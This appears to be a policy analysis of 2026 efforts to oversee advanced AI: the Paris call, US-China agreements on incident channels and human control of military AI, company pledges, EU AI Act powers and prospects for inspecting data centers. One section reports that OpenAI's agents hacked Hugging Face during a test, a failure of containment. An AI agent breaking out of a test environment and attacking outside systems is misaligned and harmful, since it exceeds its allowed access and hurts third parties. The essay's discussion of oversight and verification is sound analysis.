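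On October 13, about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body with a narrower job, setting standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks and keeping a registry of serious incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough. They wanted developers to keep such systems disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight.

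On November 9, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty participants for France's own initiative, the "Paris call". The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six signatory countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the heads of state or government of Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone took part, as did the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but none of these four countries is on the list.

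In the Élysée's official English version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories want immediate results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The official English version published by the Prime Minister of Canada leaves out "verification". This may only be an editing slip, and neither version makes verification a duty. Both place outside evaluation under the oversight of "competent national authorities", so an American company would answer to American officials.

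### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House described both in a fact sheet, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. China's foreign ministry described the outcome in terms similar to the White House's, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The same article quotes an investor who wondered whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident.

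Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The passage from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is less specific. In it, Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

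This is the most specific rule that the two governments have reportedly accepted. It applies to systems that a voluntary offer would almost certainly leave out, because a state would use its national-security exclusion for military data centers before any others. Neither government has described how the other could check that a human approved a decision. They seem willing to exchange promises about their armed forces without verification, so the agreement is weak evidence that they would accept inspectors elsewhere.

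Trump went a little further back in Washington on November 20, saying that he and Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails, the two of us" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). He did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

The United States tightened its chip controls in the same week. The Commerce Department announced new restrictions that Monday, and its licensing rule for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries took effect on the day Trump met Xi. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, remained the most advanced chip China could buy under license. Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would accept selling it none at all.

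He also said he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad, according to KJZZ. Under a later inspection agreement, an American company's data center in Brazil would come under compulsory inspection if Brazil accepted it, but the same building in Texas would receive inspectors only if Washington put it on a list. The ban would keep more of these companies' computing power in the United States, where inspection would depend on a voluntary offer.

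None of the reported terms from Washington or Shenzhen provides for inspection, a limit on compute or an exchange of chip records. Bessent had expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release. Comparing them would help prepare for inspections, because inspectors would need tests that both governments trusted, but each government would still test its own companies' models.

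### What the companies have promised

AI companies have been more open to outsiders than either government. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and he committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for its competitors. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised that his company would do the same. "Embedded" suggests that the evaluators would stay inside the company for some time, somewhat like the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants, but they would not have those inspectors' legal authority.

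On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. The commitments are voluntary and have no formal enforcement mechanism, according to CNA.

Ten companies signed the Paris call, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. According to ABC Color, developers promised to publish their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, build in ways to interrupt the models, and let qualified independent experts evaluate them. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

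Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both documents. Amazon and Oracle signed neither, although they own two of the five largest AI data centers in Epoch AI's database. No Chinese company signed either. The missing signatures matter more for a compute cap than for model testing, because inspectors counting chips would need the building owner's permission.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is the closest thing so far to a foreign inspectorate for American AI. The Trump administration had blocked American companies from giving the institute early access to their models, and it lifted the block on October 11, according to CNA. The institute can therefore examine some of the newest American models before release, which is more access than IAEA inspectors had at most American reactors. But the block showed that Washington could cut off a close ally when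 it wanted to.

The European Union does not depend on this kind of consent. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, which may include its source code. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

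The table compares these arrangements with the American nuclear offer.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the inspectors or evaluators | What can stay closed | How access can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear offer | The IAEA, though Washington can object to individuals | Facilities that Washington excludes for national security | Washington removes a facility from the list |
| Anthropic and OpenAI pledges | Probably each company | Probably whatever the company decides | The company changes its policy |
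| White House accord | Probably each company, which would hire its auditor | Probably whatever the company decides | The company stops complying |
| Paris call | Open, but the experts must be independent and qualified | Sensitive findings | A signatory stops complying |
| British testing of American models | The British government | Whatever the company does not share | The company or Washington stops it |
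| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Systems used only for military, defense or national-security purposes | The EU changes the law, or the company leaves the market |

The companies' pledges are weaker than the nuclear offer in almost every respect. The United States does not control the IAEA, whereas an evaluator that Anthropic selects and pays would have reason to stay on good terms with the company. The nuclear offer also rests on a treaty, so it is harder to abandon quietly than a company policy.

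The pledges do go further than the draft agreement in one respect, though. Two of the leading developers have volunteered for something close to model audits, which the agreement left out because companies seemed likely to resist them. Companies might therefore object less than expected to an inspector who only counted chips and read power meters. Or they might accept outsiders only if they could choose them, and the pledges are not enough to show which is true.

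The promises are mostly about how models behave. As reported, none would require a company to disclose to outsiders how many chips it has or how much computing it uses for training. An embedded evaluator might still notice a large undeclared training run by working near the people running it. Under a compute cap, the evaluator could therefore act as a whistleblower, but would be a poor replacement for an inspector with access to the records.

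The EU's powers come closest to compulsory inspection of American companies by a foreign authority. They rest on the size of the European market, so Brussels did not have to open European sites in return. The Act regulates models that companies put on the European market, so a training run in Virginia for a model that never reached Europe would be largely beyond the Commission's reach. A compute cap would have to cover such runs. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, nevertheless told Reuters in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, CNA reports.

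### Why an inspection agreement looks distant

Kyle Chan, an expert on Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" any time soon, according to The Straits Times. Chan thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead over China gave Trump room to approve talks. The same confidence gives Trump little reason to accept a limit, because a government that believes it is ahead would see a compute cap as helping its rival.

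American officials have also rejected the kind of institution that would do the inspecting. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would refuse any "globalist" scheme to control AI, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek version of a Wall Street Journal article. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that rapid progress in AI did not justify constraining it with new structures of global governance.

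This is a problem for a voluntary offer as well as for a treaty. When President Johnson made his nuclear offer in 1967, the IAEA was ten years old and had inspectors, and Johnson wanted other countries to accept the NPT. An American president today would have no AI inspection agency to invite and, under current policy, no AI treaty to promote. The United States could still make an offer on its own in principle, but it would first have to help create an agency to carry out the inspections.

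The governments asking for controls have little power to change this. Reporter.gr notes that they are mainly users of AI and that few of the leading developers are in their countries. Many analysts think a global standards body would achieve little without American and Chinese support. The countries that objected to the NPT in 1967 had more leverage because the United States needed their signatures, whereas OpenAI does not need Norway's agreement to train a model in Texas.

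Distrust between the two leaders adds to the difficulty. Bessent said that a technological lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reports. The authorities were also investigating alleged smuggling of advanced chips to China. Chinese officials would have reason to suspect that inspectors from the United States or its allies were looking for chips that had evaded export controls. A full register of Chinese data centers would show American officials how well those controls were working.

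The coming G20 summit in Miami is unlikely to bring a change of course. By July the American hosts had cut down its agenda and were presenting it as a backdrop for a meeting between Trump and Xi, according to *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026). The two are due to meet there in mid-December, with tariffs still unsettled. InfoCom reports that Støre would like Britain, which holds the next G20 presidency, to take up AI oversight. Britain had not signed his statement when it was launched.

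The case against an early deal is convincing, but stronger against a global agreement than a bilateral one. Trump dismisses schemes run by international bodies, yet he has twice agreed to something on AI with Xi in person. Mutual inspection by the United States and China would fit that pattern better than an offer to a UN agency, but it would not help a government such as Indonesia's or Brazil's that wanted its own rules to match theirs.

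### How an incident could change this

Most of the diplomacy of late 2026 came after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that summer. The leaders' call, a briefing of the UN Security Council by AI executives, the US-China incident channel, the White House accord and the Paris call all followed within about four months. Governments had talked about AI safety for years, but they moved much faster after the hack.

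A worse incident could bring the two leaders closer to verification. According to The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. Washington could deny responsibility over a telephone line, but the denial would be more believable if Beijing could check records of what a particular data center had been running that day.

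American politics might also shift. Trump replaced the White House's cyber director after a growing number of technology outages, and voters from both parties showed their opposition to unchecked data center construction in the November elections, according to KJZZ. This kind of pressure would make it easier for a president to impose conditions on the industry, though voters who dislike a data center's noise and pollution are not asking for foreign inspectors.

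The Cold War record is less encouraging about inspections. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to a hotline between Washington and Moscow in June 1963 and a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. The ban covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests because, even after coming close to nuclear war, the two governments could not agree about on-site inspections.

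An AI agreement after a crisis might take the same form. The leaders could limit each data center's power capacity, which satellites can roughly estimate, and leave the computing inside unchecked. This limit would be cheap to monitor, but developers could get around it by spreading a training run over several sites.

The discovery of Iraq's secret program in 1991 did lead to stronger inspections, but the IAEA's broader inspection powers did not take effect in the United States for more than 17 years. Because Iraq had deceived inspectors, better inspection was the obvious remedy. The Hugging Face attack was a failure to contain a system during a test, so the obvious remedies were better containment and faster warnings, which the 400 scientists and the two governments proposed. A secret training run that ended in disaster would make a much stronger case for opening data centers to inspectors.

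### Who has asked for inspection, and of whom

Among governments, the signatories of the leaders' call come closest to asking for inspection of the United States and China. They want an institution that can enable verification, and Stubb wants both countries to join it. But the call is only to explore creating such an institution, and it does not name any country whose sites inspectors should visit.

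The governments that complain most about unequal AI rules have asked for other things. The Group of 77 wants computing infrastructure, money and a say in the rules, and India objects to other countries' control over supplies. Five members of the group did sign the leaders' call: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Their leaders evidently saw no conflict between wanting access to AI and wanting checks on its developers. The statement calls for more oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits.

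Civil-society critics mostly want national governments to act against the companies. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the effort to address the risks but warned that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He said that governments were losing control over companies, not over a technology. He argued that the EU and the American government could already hold developers liable under existing laws, and that the threat of prison sentences or fines in the billions would soon stop developers from behaving irresponsibly.

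The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, takes a similar position. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, its president, Aguirre (2026), urged every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm and bar those that fail basic safety requirements from its market. A country can do all of this without getting inspectors into the United States. It would work best for large markets, since a company could more easily give up sales in a small market such as Moldova than in the EU.

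The commentary in *The Tribune* on the US-China dialogue came closer to demanding inspection of both leaders, but it was one newspaper's opinion. No government is publicly asking the leading AI powers to accept inspection too, as Canada asked the nuclear powers to do in 1967.

Canada faced a draft treaty that would have sent inspectors to its own plants but not to American ones. No government faces that choice over data centers today, so the lack of demand for inspections of American data centers is weak evidence of how governments would react to a compute cap. It does suggest that an American offer to open a few data centers now would answer a complaint that hardly anyone has made. The governments most likely to welcome the offer are those that signed the leaders' call, and they would want to know whether an international body could choose the sites.
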